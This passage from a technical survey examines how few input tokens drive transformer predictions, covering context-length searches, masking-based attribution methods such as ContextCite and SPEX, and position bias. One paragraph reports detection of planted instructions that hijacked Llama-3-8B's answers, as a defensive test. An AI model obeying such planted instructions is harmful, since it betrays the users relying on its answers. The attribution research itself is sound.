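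The filter removes every prediction that is wrong or uncertain when the model is given the full text, so a larger share of those left are easy ones, such as the second half of a familiar name. If half of all predictions passed the filter, the main result would cover only about 40 percent of all predictions.

The search also starts at 32 tokens, so a prediction that needs three tokens counts the same as one that needs 30. In long documents, the next length tested is 96. The results therefore cannot be used to test a claim about five to ten tokens. For the shorter texts, about a tenth of the sequences had at most 100 tokens, so the last 64 or 96 were most or all of the input.

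Finally, MCL covers only unbroken stretches of recent text. Suppose a prediction depends only on the last token and a single-token name 3,000 tokens earlier. The smallest sufficient subset has two tokens, but the MCL is about 3,000. MCL is therefore never smaller than the size of the smallest sufficient subset, and is often much larger.

The remaining fifth to a quarter of predictions form a long tail. In long documents, the number of predictions with a given MCL falls roughly as a power of the MCL, with an exponent between 1.5 and 2. If that held up to 7,000 tokens, about 2 to 6 percent of the predictions would need more than the last 960 tokens. A prediction rarely depends on text that far back, but when it does, a model limited to recent text will get it wrong or be less confident in it.

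### What counts as the same output

In the distance profiles, it took about 170 of 256 tokens to account for 90 percent of the influence, yet 96 recent tokens are enough for most predictions in texts of 6,000 tokens. The results differ mainly because influence includes every small shift in the output, while MCL requires only that the correct token stay clearly ahead of the others.

The test functions show how much this matters. Suppose we remove a bit by redrawing it at random, and for each of three requirements we find the smallest subset of an input's bits that meets it.

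| | Single bit | Parity of 8 | Majority of 255 | Address function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output is the more likely one | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct output leads by at least 0.2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Correct output is certain | 1 | 8 | 128 | 9 |

For the majority function on 255 bits, fixing five bits that agree with the output is enough to meet the second requirement. If the other 250 bits are random, the output stays the same 62 percent of the time, a lead of about 0.25 over the opposite output. Yet the function depends equally on all 255 bits. Finding a sufficient subset of five tokens is therefore no evidence that the other tokens don't matter. It may only show that those five make the output more likely when the rest are unknown.

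For the address function, seven bits are enough. Six address bits narrow the possible data bits to four, and the seventh bit is the correct one of those four, which gives a lead of ¼. Determining the output with certainty requires all nine bits.

Vakilian and colleagues also introduce a stricter measure, the distributionally aware minimal context length (DaMCL). This is the smallest number of recent tokens that gives nearly the same probabilities for all next tokens as the full text does. It doesn't require knowing the correct token, and it can take account of how a model samples its words. To compare two sets of probabilities p and p′ with average q, they use the Jensen–Shannon distance:

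$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,p') = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_u p(u)\log\frac{p(u)}{q(u)} + \tfrac12\sum_u p'(u)\log\frac{p'(u)}{q(u)}}$$

It is 0 for identical probabilities and, with natural logarithms, about 0.83 for sets with no token in common. With LLaMA-3-8B, far fewer predictions met this requirement than the MCL requirement.

| | Correct token leads (MCL) | All probabilities similar (DaMCL) |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports, last 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
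| News, last 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia, last 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

The result also depends on how similar the probabilities must be. With a maximum distance of 0.2, short contexts were still the most common, though less so than for MCL. With a maximum of 0.1, the distribution of DaMCL became flatter and partly U-shaped. Many predictions needed either just the last tenth of the text or nearly all of it, and fewer fell in between. The peak near full length came mainly from texts of up to 200 tokens. In long documents, models rarely needed the whole text, even with a maximum of 0.1.

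The most likely token can change even when the distance is within 0.1. If two tokens share all the probability, one of them can fall from 57 to 43 percent. A rise from 60 to 95 percent gives a distance of 0.31 and fails both thresholds, although the most likely token stays the same. Neither measure is therefore a stricter version of the other.

The results fit the long tails in the distance profiles. Removing distant text usually leaves the most likely token unchanged but shifts the probabilities of the others. The claim that few input tokens drive the output is therefore much closer to the truth for the most likely token than for the full probability distribution.

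### Four ways to remove a token

A transformer has no standard way to ignore a token, so every search has to choose one, and the choice can change the result.

Deleting the token is the simplest method, but it shifts all later tokens and joins words that were not adjacent. Deleting "not", for example, leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

Replacing a token with a mask symbol keeps the other tokens in their positions. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in written-out reasoning, therefore replaces a phrase of k tokens with k mask symbols. It avoids deletion, which changes both the grammar and the pattern of attention, and word substitution, which adds new content. Carter and colleagues instead replaced each embedding with the average embedding. Using values sampled from the data changed the predictions by about the same amount, but using zeros changed them more, so a blank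 replacement is not always neutral.

A third method keeps the token in the text but blocks attention to it by setting its attention weight to zero. Vakilian and colleagues used this method to cut texts short without changing the positions of the remaining tokens. The block must apply at every position and in every layer, because if only the last position is blocked from attending to a name, the tokens in between can still pass on information about the name.

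Resampling replaces the token with a plausible word, so the text still looks natural. But if a language model generates the replacement from the context, it may put back the information that the experiment meant to remove. For example, if "France" is removed from "Paris, the capital of France", the most plausible replacement is "France". Removing the word would then appear to have no effect, however much the model being tested relies on it.

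### The objection from unnatural text

A serious objection to all these searches is that the reduced texts are unlike anything the model saw in training. As with noisy text, the output may change only because the input is strange, which makes unimportant tokens look necessary. The output may also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the full text, as with the one-word question "did".

GPT-2's behavior justifies the concern. When Vafa and colleagues gave it only the word "the", at a position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. GPT-2 also has no mask symbol. RoBERTa has one, but it was trained with only about 15 percent of the tokens hidden, while keeping 10 tokens out of 256 hides 96 percent.

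One reply is to train the model on incomplete texts. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts with random words missing, which stopped the repetition without reducing its accuracy on complete texts. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends similar training and reports that models trained this way handled missing words much better, whichever removal method the researchers used. But the results then describe the retrained model. The subsets of 7.1 and 17.9 tokens come from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the original could need more or fewer.

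Another reply is to have a language model fill the gaps so the text stays natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that texts filled this way stay close to what the tested models normally see. It also finds that models fine-tuned for one task tolerate damaged inputs better than general-purpose models do. The objection is therefore stronger for the pretrained models studied here.

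It matters much less for MCL. The last 96 tokens of a government report are ordinary text that starts mid-document, and training data contains plenty of such text. This is a good reason to trust the result on recent text more than the counts for scattered words.

For scattered words, the best safeguard is a control that removes the same number of other tokens, as Yuan and colleagues did with random lines. Repeating the search with a second removal method would also help. If the same ten tokens are sufficient both when the others are masked and when they are resampled several times, the result is unlikely to come from the model's reaction to mask symbols or from one lucky set of replacements.

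## Random masking and sparse models of the output

Random masking tests many more subsets of a text's words than a greedy search, which follows one path through them and ends with one sufficient subset. Researchers hide a random half of the words, record the output, repeat this many times, and fit a formula that predicts the output from which words were hidden. The formula can show how words act together, including when one word makes up for the loss of another.

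So far, each variable has been the token at one position in the text. With random masking, the text stays fixed, and the variable $x_i$ records only whether word i is visible (+1) or masked (−1). The output f(x) is one number that the model computes from the masked text, such as the probability of the answer it gave to the full text.

The researcher draws the masks at random, so the variables are independent fair bits, unlike the words of a text. Influence and the Fourier expansion therefore apply exactly as they do to Boolean functions. Each mask function is defined for a single text, so the result describes per-input dependence. In the telephone list, for example, asking about a different name would give a different mask function.

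The disadvantage of random masking is that it very rarely leaves the text nearly complete. In a 256-word text, a mask almost always leaves between 104 and 152 words visible. The formula is therefore fitted to half-hidden texts, which are open to the objection that they are unnatural input. Its predictions for the full text, or for a text with only ten words left, are extrapolations.

### A sparse linear fit

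*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-step method to look for the sentences in a document that led a model to make a particular statement.

1. Draw random subsets of the document's sentences, keeping each sentence with probability ½ and deleting the rest.
2. For each subset, compute the probability p that the model generates the original statement, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). This number has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear formula better than a probability does.
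3. Fit one weight per sentence with LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_j\Big(y_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $y_j$ is the converted probability for subset j, and $v_{ji}$ is 1 if that subset includes sentence i and 0 otherwise. The penalty sets many small weights to exactly zero.

In one example, the document had 98 sentences and 32 runs of the model were enough. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to determine 98 weights and a constant. With LASSO, the number of runs needed grows only as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. If the logarithm is natural and the constant factor is one, 32 runs would be enough for about seven relevant sentences out of 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect here.

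A short list of non-zero weights is not in itself evidence that few sentences matter, because the penalty favours short lists. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also counted relevant sentences directly. They had Llama-3-8B summarise news articles and answer questions about Wikipedia pages, with up to 1,000 examples of each. They then removed one sentence at a time, and called a sentence relevant if its removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long documents. (The articles averaged 32 sentences and the Wikipedia pages 103.)

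Small changes per token are enough to reach this threshold, because the probability of a statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a statement of 20 tokens, an average change of 3.5 percent per token suffices. The result is more convincing because so few sentences reached the threshold. But removing one sentence at a time misses facts that the document repeats.

Random masking can detect repeated facts. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two copies of a fact is visible, and 0 otherwise. Each copy is hidden in half of the random masks, and the other copy then determines the output, so a linear fit without a penalty gives each copy a weight of ½. With five copies, each weight drops to 1/16, which the penalty might set to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear formula fails when many sentences contain the same information.

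They also tested the method on documents containing a planted instruction meant to hijack the model's answer. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted instruction had the largest weight. This is good evidence that the method can find a single decisive passage.

Even five sentences of 20 words each contain 100 words, which is still a lot of tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also masked single words, on questions that require counting or adding up facts in a paragraph, and the linear formula predicted the effects less well than when they masked sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, or that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Some answers depended mainly on a few words. For one question about a football game, the two highest word weights were 14.1 and 7.1, and the third was 1.5.

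These counts also leave out everything the method never masks, including the question and the earlier part of the model's answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may appear not to depend on the document, because the birth year is still visible in the first.

### A double negative

A linear formula gives each word one score, regardless of the other words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead, using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the model's judgment from positive to negative. Methods that score words individually give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, even though "fails" is negative on its own.

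A simplified version with only these two words as variables shows why. The values are invented, but the signs in the left-hand column match the behavior Kang and colleagues describe.

| | "fails" visible | "fails" masked |
|---|---|---|
| "never" visible | +1 | −1 |
| "never" masked | −1 | +1 |

Masking either word alone in the full sentence lowers the output by 2, so each word gets a score of +2. Adding these scores predicts that masking both words lowers the output by 4, to −3, but the true value is +1. Averaging over all four masks doesn't help, because each word raises the output by 2 when the other is visible and lowers it by 2 when the other is masked, so both have an average effect of zero.

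The Fourier expansion has a single term, $f = x_{\text{never}}\,x_{\text{fails}}$. Kang and colleagues call a group of words with a large coefficient an interaction, and the interaction between "never" and "fails" completely describes the double negative.

To compare formulas, they use a measure of faithfulness called R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x\big(f(x)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

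Here $\hat f$ is the formula's prediction and $\bar f$ is the average output over all masks. A perfect formula scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one less accurate than that scores below 0. In the example, the best linear formula scores 0 and the single product scores 1. SHAP, a popular method that divides the output among the words, scored −6.77 on reviews of 256 to 511 words, because the values it gives to words are not designed to predict the effects of random masks.

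### SPEX: masks from an error-correcting code

Including interactions in a regression quickly becomes impossible, because 256 words form 8.8 billion groups of five. SPEX finds the large Fourier coefficients without testing each group. It relies on the spectrum being sparse, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero.

1. *Sort the coefficients into bins.* Choose eight random groups of words. There are 256 ways to select some of these groups, and each gives one mask: start with every word masked, then switch the words in each selected group between masked and visible. The 256 outputs do not reveal individual coefficients, but they do give the sums of the coefficients in 256 bins. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large one.
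2. *Identify the words.* Switch another fixed group of words in all 256 masks and run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if its words include an odd number of the switched ones. The signs over many such switches therefore reveal which words the coefficient belongs to.
3. *Subtract and repeat.* Remove the identified coefficients from the bins, which may leave a single large coefficient in a bin that had two. Continue until no more can be identified.

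The second step is easiest to see for single words. Suppose 256 words are numbered from 0 to 255 in binary, and we switch all words whose first digit is 1, then all whose second digit is 1, and so on. After eight switches, the signs give the word's number in binary. For groups of up to about five words, SPEX uses 45 switches taken from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The code can correct some of the wrong signs, which occur because small coefficients in the same bin act as noise.

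SPEX repeats the procedure with three sets of random groups, so two coefficients that share a bin in one set are usually in different bins in another. For a text of 256 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 runs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT trained to judge sentiment. They also tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions from two datasets, masking words in DROP and whole sentences in HotpotQA. For the reviews, f was the score for a positive judgment, and for the questions it measured how likely the model was to generate its original answer. The table compares SPEX with the better of two linear fits.

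| | R² of linear fit | R² of SPEX | Coefficients in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

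Interactions clearly matter, though the gain over a linear fit ranges from 0.04 to 0.24 in these rows. The number of coefficients and R² both fall as reviews get longer, so the lower counts may reflect what SPEX failed to recover. They are not evidence that longer reviews have simpler mask functions.

For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX recovered about one in $10^{77}$ of all possible coefficients. This ratio is little evidence of sparsity, because any list short enough to store would be a tiny fraction of $2^{256}$ coefficients. The ratio is informative for the shortest reviews, where SPEX recovered 37 percent of all possible coefficients on average. On the longer reviews, 100 coefficients reach an R² of 0.76, which is better evidence of sparsity.

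R² also doesn't measure how many words matter. The linear R² is 0.67 for a function that returns 1 only if two particular words are both visible, and 0.64 for a majority vote of 255 words. The linear R² of 0.62 for the longer reviews would be unsurprising whether the output depended on a few words or many.

### Replacing the words that SPEX finds

Kang and colleagues also tested one of their examples without masks. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, still gave the wrong answer 92 percent of the time.

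SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

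This is strong evidence that the four words together caused the error, because the text with synonyms was still natural. It does not show that the four words would produce the answer without the rest of the puzzle. The important words also depend on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did about as badly on the puzzle, but the strongest interactions SPEX found for it involved other words, including "you haven't yet".

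### ProxySPEX: reading coefficients off trees

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per text is impractical. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same R² with about a tenth as many runs. It fits a model that is fast to run, then computes that model's Fourier coefficients instead of the large model's.

1. Draw random masks and run the language model on each masked text.
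2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. A tree asks whether one word is visible, then another, and ends in a predicted output.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. A further regression can then adjust their values.

The third step is exact and needs no more runs of the language model. For example, suppose a tree splits on "never" and then on "fails". The coefficient of "fails" is +1 on the branch where "never" is visible and −1 on the other branch. The coefficient of "fails" alone is half the sum of these two values, which is 0, and the coefficient of the pair is half their difference, which is 1.

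Finding that tree is harder because the training algorithm adds the question that improves the prediction most, and in the simplified double negative neither word improves it alone. ProxySPEX therefore works best if large interactions come with large coefficients for smaller groups of the same words. Butler and colleagues call this property hierarchy and confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse without it.

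To measure hierarchy in real models, they ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images, using 20 samples, until R² exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one word at a time from its group and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true for more than 80 percent of the smaller groups.

This rate includes single words, which pass almost automatically because removing the word leaves the empty group, whose coefficient is the average output. If 60 percent of the list were single words, a rate of 50 percent among groups of two or more words would give 80 percent overall. A second measure supports hierarchy better, since nearly 100 percent of the groups on the list can be built up one word at a time with every intermediate group also on the list.

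For the main comparison, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a text of 256 words. They report that ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than LASSO on average on film reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and captioned images. (The Llama models for the two question sets are listed with 8 billion parameters in the main text and 3 billion in the appendix.) They also used each method's formula to choose which words to remove from the full text, and removing the words ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those LASSO chose. This test matters because it starts from the full text, which random masks almost never leave intact.

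For reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients gave the same R² as all the coefficients of the fitted trees. These 200 are therefore enough to approximate the trees' predictions, but the approximation will include any errors the trees make in predicting the language model's output.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to ProxySPEX in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their own method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees, but it can then apply a correction by estimating the interactions in the part of the output that the trees fail to predict. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction is mainly useful for fewer than 30 inputs. With more inputs, estimating interactions of up to $k$ words in a text of $n$ words takes many more than $n^{k-1}$ runs, which is far more than 65,536 for groups of three among 256 words.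 Thies and colleagues therefore recommend omitting the correction for long texts unless very many runs are possible, and without it the result again describes the trees.

Modeling interactions may not always be worth the extra work. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a sparse linear fit to attention heads instead of words. With 300 runs, the linear fit was about as good as ProxySPEX with 500 at finding the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues had used for a similar search.

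The evidence also comes from few tasks, and the word-level result of 200 coefficients comes from a classifier trained to judge sentiment. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) ask for tests on at least dozens of diverse tasks before anyone relies on such methods. They count SPEX among the methods that struggle to meet some of the paper's criteria. Yu also co-authored SPEX and ProxySPEX.

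### Few coefficients or few words

A function can have a sparse spectrum without being a small junta, since 200 coefficients could belong to 200 different words. Conversely, a function of only eight words can have 256 coefficients. The table gives four examples, leaving out the constant term. Its last column counts terms in another expansion, where each term is 1 if all the words in a group are visible and 0 otherwise.

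| | Words that matter | Fourier terms | "All visible" terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 200 single words | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Parity of 8 words | 8 | 1 | 255 |
| 1 if all 8 words are visible | 8 | 255 | 1 |
| 1 if any of 8 words is visible | 8 | 255 | 255 |

The number of terms therefore depends partly on the chosen expansion. If a fact takes eight words to state and all eight are necessary, the Fourier expansion needs all 256 possible terms, while the other expansion needs only one.

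For the reviews, 200 coefficients must involve at least eight words, because seven words have only 128 subsets. Without hierarchy, they could involve every word of a 512-word review, since 200 groups of five can include up to 1,000 words. With hierarchy, every group can be built up one word at a time from other groups in the list, so each coefficient adds at most one new word. The empty group adds none, so the published figure is compatible with as few as eight relevant words and as many as 199.

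Several studies from 2026 report sparse interactions in newer language models. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) finds that very few combinations of words or phrases have significant effects in Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4. It uses some terms that apply when all the words or phrases in a combination are visible, and others that apply when any of them is visible. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the top 3 to 5 percent of interactions closely reproduce a model's output on every possible masked version of an input.

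Testing every masked version is feasible only with few variables. Ten variables have 1,024 interactions, and the top 3 percent, about 31, could easily include all ten variables. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) explains that studies of this kind often need only a small set of meaningful variables. Using a small set is reasonable for comparing models, but choosing it in advance makes it impossible to find out how many words of a long text matter.

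### Counting the words

The coefficients that SPEX and ProxySPEX recover provide most of the information needed to count the words that drive the output, because they determine every word's influence. Sorting the words by influence would show how concentrated the influence is within a single text. For the functions in the table, this would give eight equally influential words for each of the last three and 200 for the first, regardless of how many terms each function has.

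As the address function showed, a few words can have most of the influence without being enough to predict the output. A better count asks how much of the output's variation a set of words W can explain without the others. If F(S) is the coefficient of group S, this share is

$$V(W) = \frac{\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subseteq W} F(S)^2}{\sum_{S\neq\emptyset} F(S)^2}$$

V(W) includes only groups that lie entirely within W, and it equals the highest R² that any formula using only the words in W can reach. The size of the smallest W with V(W) ≥ 0.9 would directly measure how many words drive the output on that text, at least under random masking. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues report this number.

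We can show that a set of words explains 90 percent of the variation only if the recovered coefficients explain at least that much. The R² of 0.76 that SPEX reached on reviews of 256 to 511 words is too low, because the unexplained 24 percent could come from a few more words or from hundreds. But to measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on reviews of this length until R² exceeded 0.9. Counting the words in those results would require no further runs of the model.

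In principle, identifying a small set of words takes little information. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats masking as communication over a noisy channel, where the message is the set of k features that matter. Choosing 10 words out of 256 takes about 58 bits, so at least 58 runs would be needed if each run supplied one bit. Noise and interactions raise that number, but the thousands of runs in these experiments are needed mostly to estimate how the words combine.

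To compare the result with the five to ten tokens that Haris and colleagues found, one would run ProxySPEX on GPT-2 with many 256-token texts, using the next token's score as the output. At the largest budget, this would take 16,384 model runs per text, not many more than replacing every token 50 times. Comparing the positions in the smallest sets across texts would show whether the output depends on the same positions in every text or on different positions in each. One would also need to test each set directly by showing the model only those tokens, because random masks leave about 128 tokens visible and almost never as few as ten.

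## Why a transformer would come to depend on few tokens

A transformer could depend on few tokens because of its architecture, because training favours such dependence, or because the text it learned from rarely requires more. If the architecture is responsible, the dependence should exist before training. If training is responsible, the dependence should appear even in models trained on data where good predictions require many tokens. If the text is responsible, the dependence should be absent from those models.

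### How the mask favours the first token

GPT-2's mask, which hides later positions, gives the first token more weight than later ones even when attention is uniform. Suppose there are four tokens and two layers, and each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. After one layer, position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, and position 4 is a quarter of each token. In the second layer, position 4 averages the mixtures at all four positions. Token 1 is in all of them, so its share is ¼(1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼), or about 0.52. Token 4 is in only one of them, so its share is ¼ × ¼, or about 0.06.

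Real layers also have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to the result of attention. If half of each layer's output comes directly from its input, the last position keeps much more of its own token, and the shares form a U, high at both ends of the sequence.

| Share in the last position of | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
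| Half passed straight through | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Half passed straight through, no mask | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with attention only and bounded parameters, the first token's share approaches 1 at every position as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. This is because a softmax gives every visible token some weight, so every position keeps some route back to token 1. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but does not stop it.

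Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this drift. ALiBi, for example, lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount m for every step of distance, so in a single layer the nearest token gets the most weight. But over several layers, more routes connect tokens that are farther apart, and by Wu and colleagues' formula the most influential token in a network of H layers is about $(H-1)/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With 12 layers and m = 0.1, this is about 105 positions.

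They also trained small attention-only networks to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. Although the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, adding layers shifted the networks' preference towards the beginning with every position encoding they tried.

### From four tokens to 256

Chowdhury works out the version with residual connections for any number of tokens and layers. Let M be the matrix of equal attention, whose row i has 1/i in its first i places, and let α be the share of each layer's output that comes from attention. One layer is then

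$$N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$$

and the last row of $N^H$ gives each token's share after H layers. For 256 tokens and 12 layers, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the formula gives these values.

| Share from attention (α) | First token | Token 128 | Last token | Tokens with at least a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 2 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 28% | 1 |

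The U-shape of the four-token example is therefore fragile. With α at 50 percent, the last token has only a fifteenth of an equal share of the influence, because the direct route halves its contribution 12 times. For the last token to have at least a tenth of the total influence, α must be below about 17.5 percent, and the first token then has less than 6 percent. No value of α gives at least a tenth to both the first and last tokens, or to more than two tokens overall.

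Haris and colleagues found five to ten such tokens, with the first and last the most influential. Equal attention with the same mixing in every layer can therefore explain where the peaks in influence are, but not how many there are or how the first and last tokens can both be so influential. The rest must come from unequal attention, mixing that differs between layers, or parts of the network that this model leaves out.

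The prediction holds for real untrained networks. Chowdhury initialised the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random parameters and computed the gradient at each of 2,048 positions. The resulting ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the theory's prediction. Removing the position encoding made almost no difference, and untrained GPT-2 models had the same U-shape.

Training the same model kept the U-shape but raised the ratio between the curve's highest and lowest points from about 100 to about 1,000. The peak at the last token widened to cover the final 10 to 15 percent of the text, and new spikes appeared where one document ended and another began. Before training, the curve had an isolated spike at the last token rather than a gradual slope, which fits the finding that power-law decay with distance appears in trained models but not in untrained ones.

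Chowdhury differentiates the sum of all the output scores, which weakens the comparison. Adding the same number to every score changes this sum but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Using the sum is harmless in an untrained network, where every output has roughly the same profile, but a trained network's prediction could have a different profile from the sum.

### A test on ten trained models

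*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the residual-aware theory mentioned earlier, lets the mixing differ from layer to layer. It shows that the mask moves influence towards the beginning, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. It also shows that in an infinitely deep network, later tokens keep some influence if the attention shares of all the layers add up to a finite total. If the total is infinite, as it is for any fixed share, the first token ends up with all the influence.

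To predict the profile of a real model, they first measure the attention share λ of each layer:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{out}}\rVert + \lVert \text{Attn}\rVert - \lVert X_{\text{in}}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{out}}\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for length. If the layer's input has length 10 and attention adds 1 in the same direction, the share is 1/11. They then multiply the layers together, as in the example above, and compare the result with the average gradient of the probability of the model's most likely next token.

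The test covered 30 combinations of model and text collection, with ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Inputs in the main comparison had 256 tokens, the same length Haris and colleagues used. The error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance influence has to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for attention only, 0.60 with half of every layer passed straight through, and 0.09 with the measured shares. Strengthening or weakening attention in six models moved influence in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

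This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual connection determines roughly where influence goes, but much weaker evidence about how few tokens hold that influence. An error of 0.09 corresponds to moving all the influence by 23 positions. If the last token holds half of the influence and a theory spreads that half evenly over the last 20 tokens, the error is only about 0.02, although the two profiles differ completely in how many tokens stand out.

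The shares λ also come from trained models, so the test does not separate the effect of architecture from that of training. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content information from the attention weights and still predicted the profiles, with errors from 0.02 to 0.15. For the other models, they used each model's own attention averaged over many texts, which includes whatever the model learned about positions in training.

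### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of which word is there. The usual explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and it learns during training to put it on the first token.

Wu and colleagues instead propose a structural reason, connecting sinks to tokens that every position can reach, directly or through other tokens. Only the first token has this property. Their theory fits two earlier observations. In models whose attention covers only a window of recent tokens, the sink is still at the start of the whole text, not at the start of each window. In models where all positions can see a whole group of opening tokens, every token in the group becomes a sink. Sinks also weaken when a function that can return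 zero replaces the softmax, but this supports both explanations equally, because such a function also lets a head attend to nothing.

Chowdhury goes further and argues that sinks originate in the geometry of the untrained network. But the four-token example has no sink. The last position gives each token exactly a quarter of its attention in both layers, and token 1 reaches a share of 0.52 only because the effects of the two layers compound. The theories explain why influence accumulates at the first token and why that position is a convenient place for a sink, but the uneven attention itself has to come from training.

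A sink can also have little influence. Attention multiplies each token's weight by a value vector computed from that token, so even a weight of 90 percent adds almost nothing if the vector is close to zero. In a model with a causal mask, the first position attends only to itself, so it can't carry information about any other token. If that position holds a start marker, it carries no information about the text.

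### RoBERTa and BERT have no mask

None of this can explain the peaks at both ends in RoBERTa and BERT, because their positions can attend in both directions. In the last row of the four-token table, which has equal attention and no mask, each position keeps a large share of its own token and gets the same amount from each of the others, so the first token has no advantage.

The peaks could instead come from the special tokens at the start and end of the input, if Haris and colleagues counted them among the 256. These tokens are in the same places in nearly all the training data, and the first one often serves as a summary of the whole text.

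One could easily check this by measuring the profile with the symbols in place, without them, and with both moved to the middle of the text. If the peaks move with the symbols, the symbols cause them, but if the peaks stay at the ends, the models have learned something about the positions themselves. Both models normally receive texts with the symbols, so briefly training them further on texts without the symbols would make the comparison fairer.

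Models without a mask can learn to prefer the two ends. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on lists in which the matching item was always first or last. Networks with position encodings became better at finding items at both ends, whether or not they had a mask. Without position encodings, the network with a mask learned to prefer only the beginning.

### A bias towards low sensitivity

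The explanation from training starts from average sensitivity, also called total influence. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time. Transformers with random parameters drawn from a wide range mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, much lower than those of random LSTMs. When both kinds of network memorized random labels for 1,000 bit strings, the transformers again computed less sensitive functions.

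They then trained both models on juntas. With 30,000 examples, transformers learned the parity of 4 bits hidden among 40 almost perfectly, while LSTMs memorised the examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Transformers still learned the right function when 5 to 20 percent of the training labels were wrong. In another test, transformers learned all ten random functions of 5 bits out of 50, with a tenth of the labels wrong.

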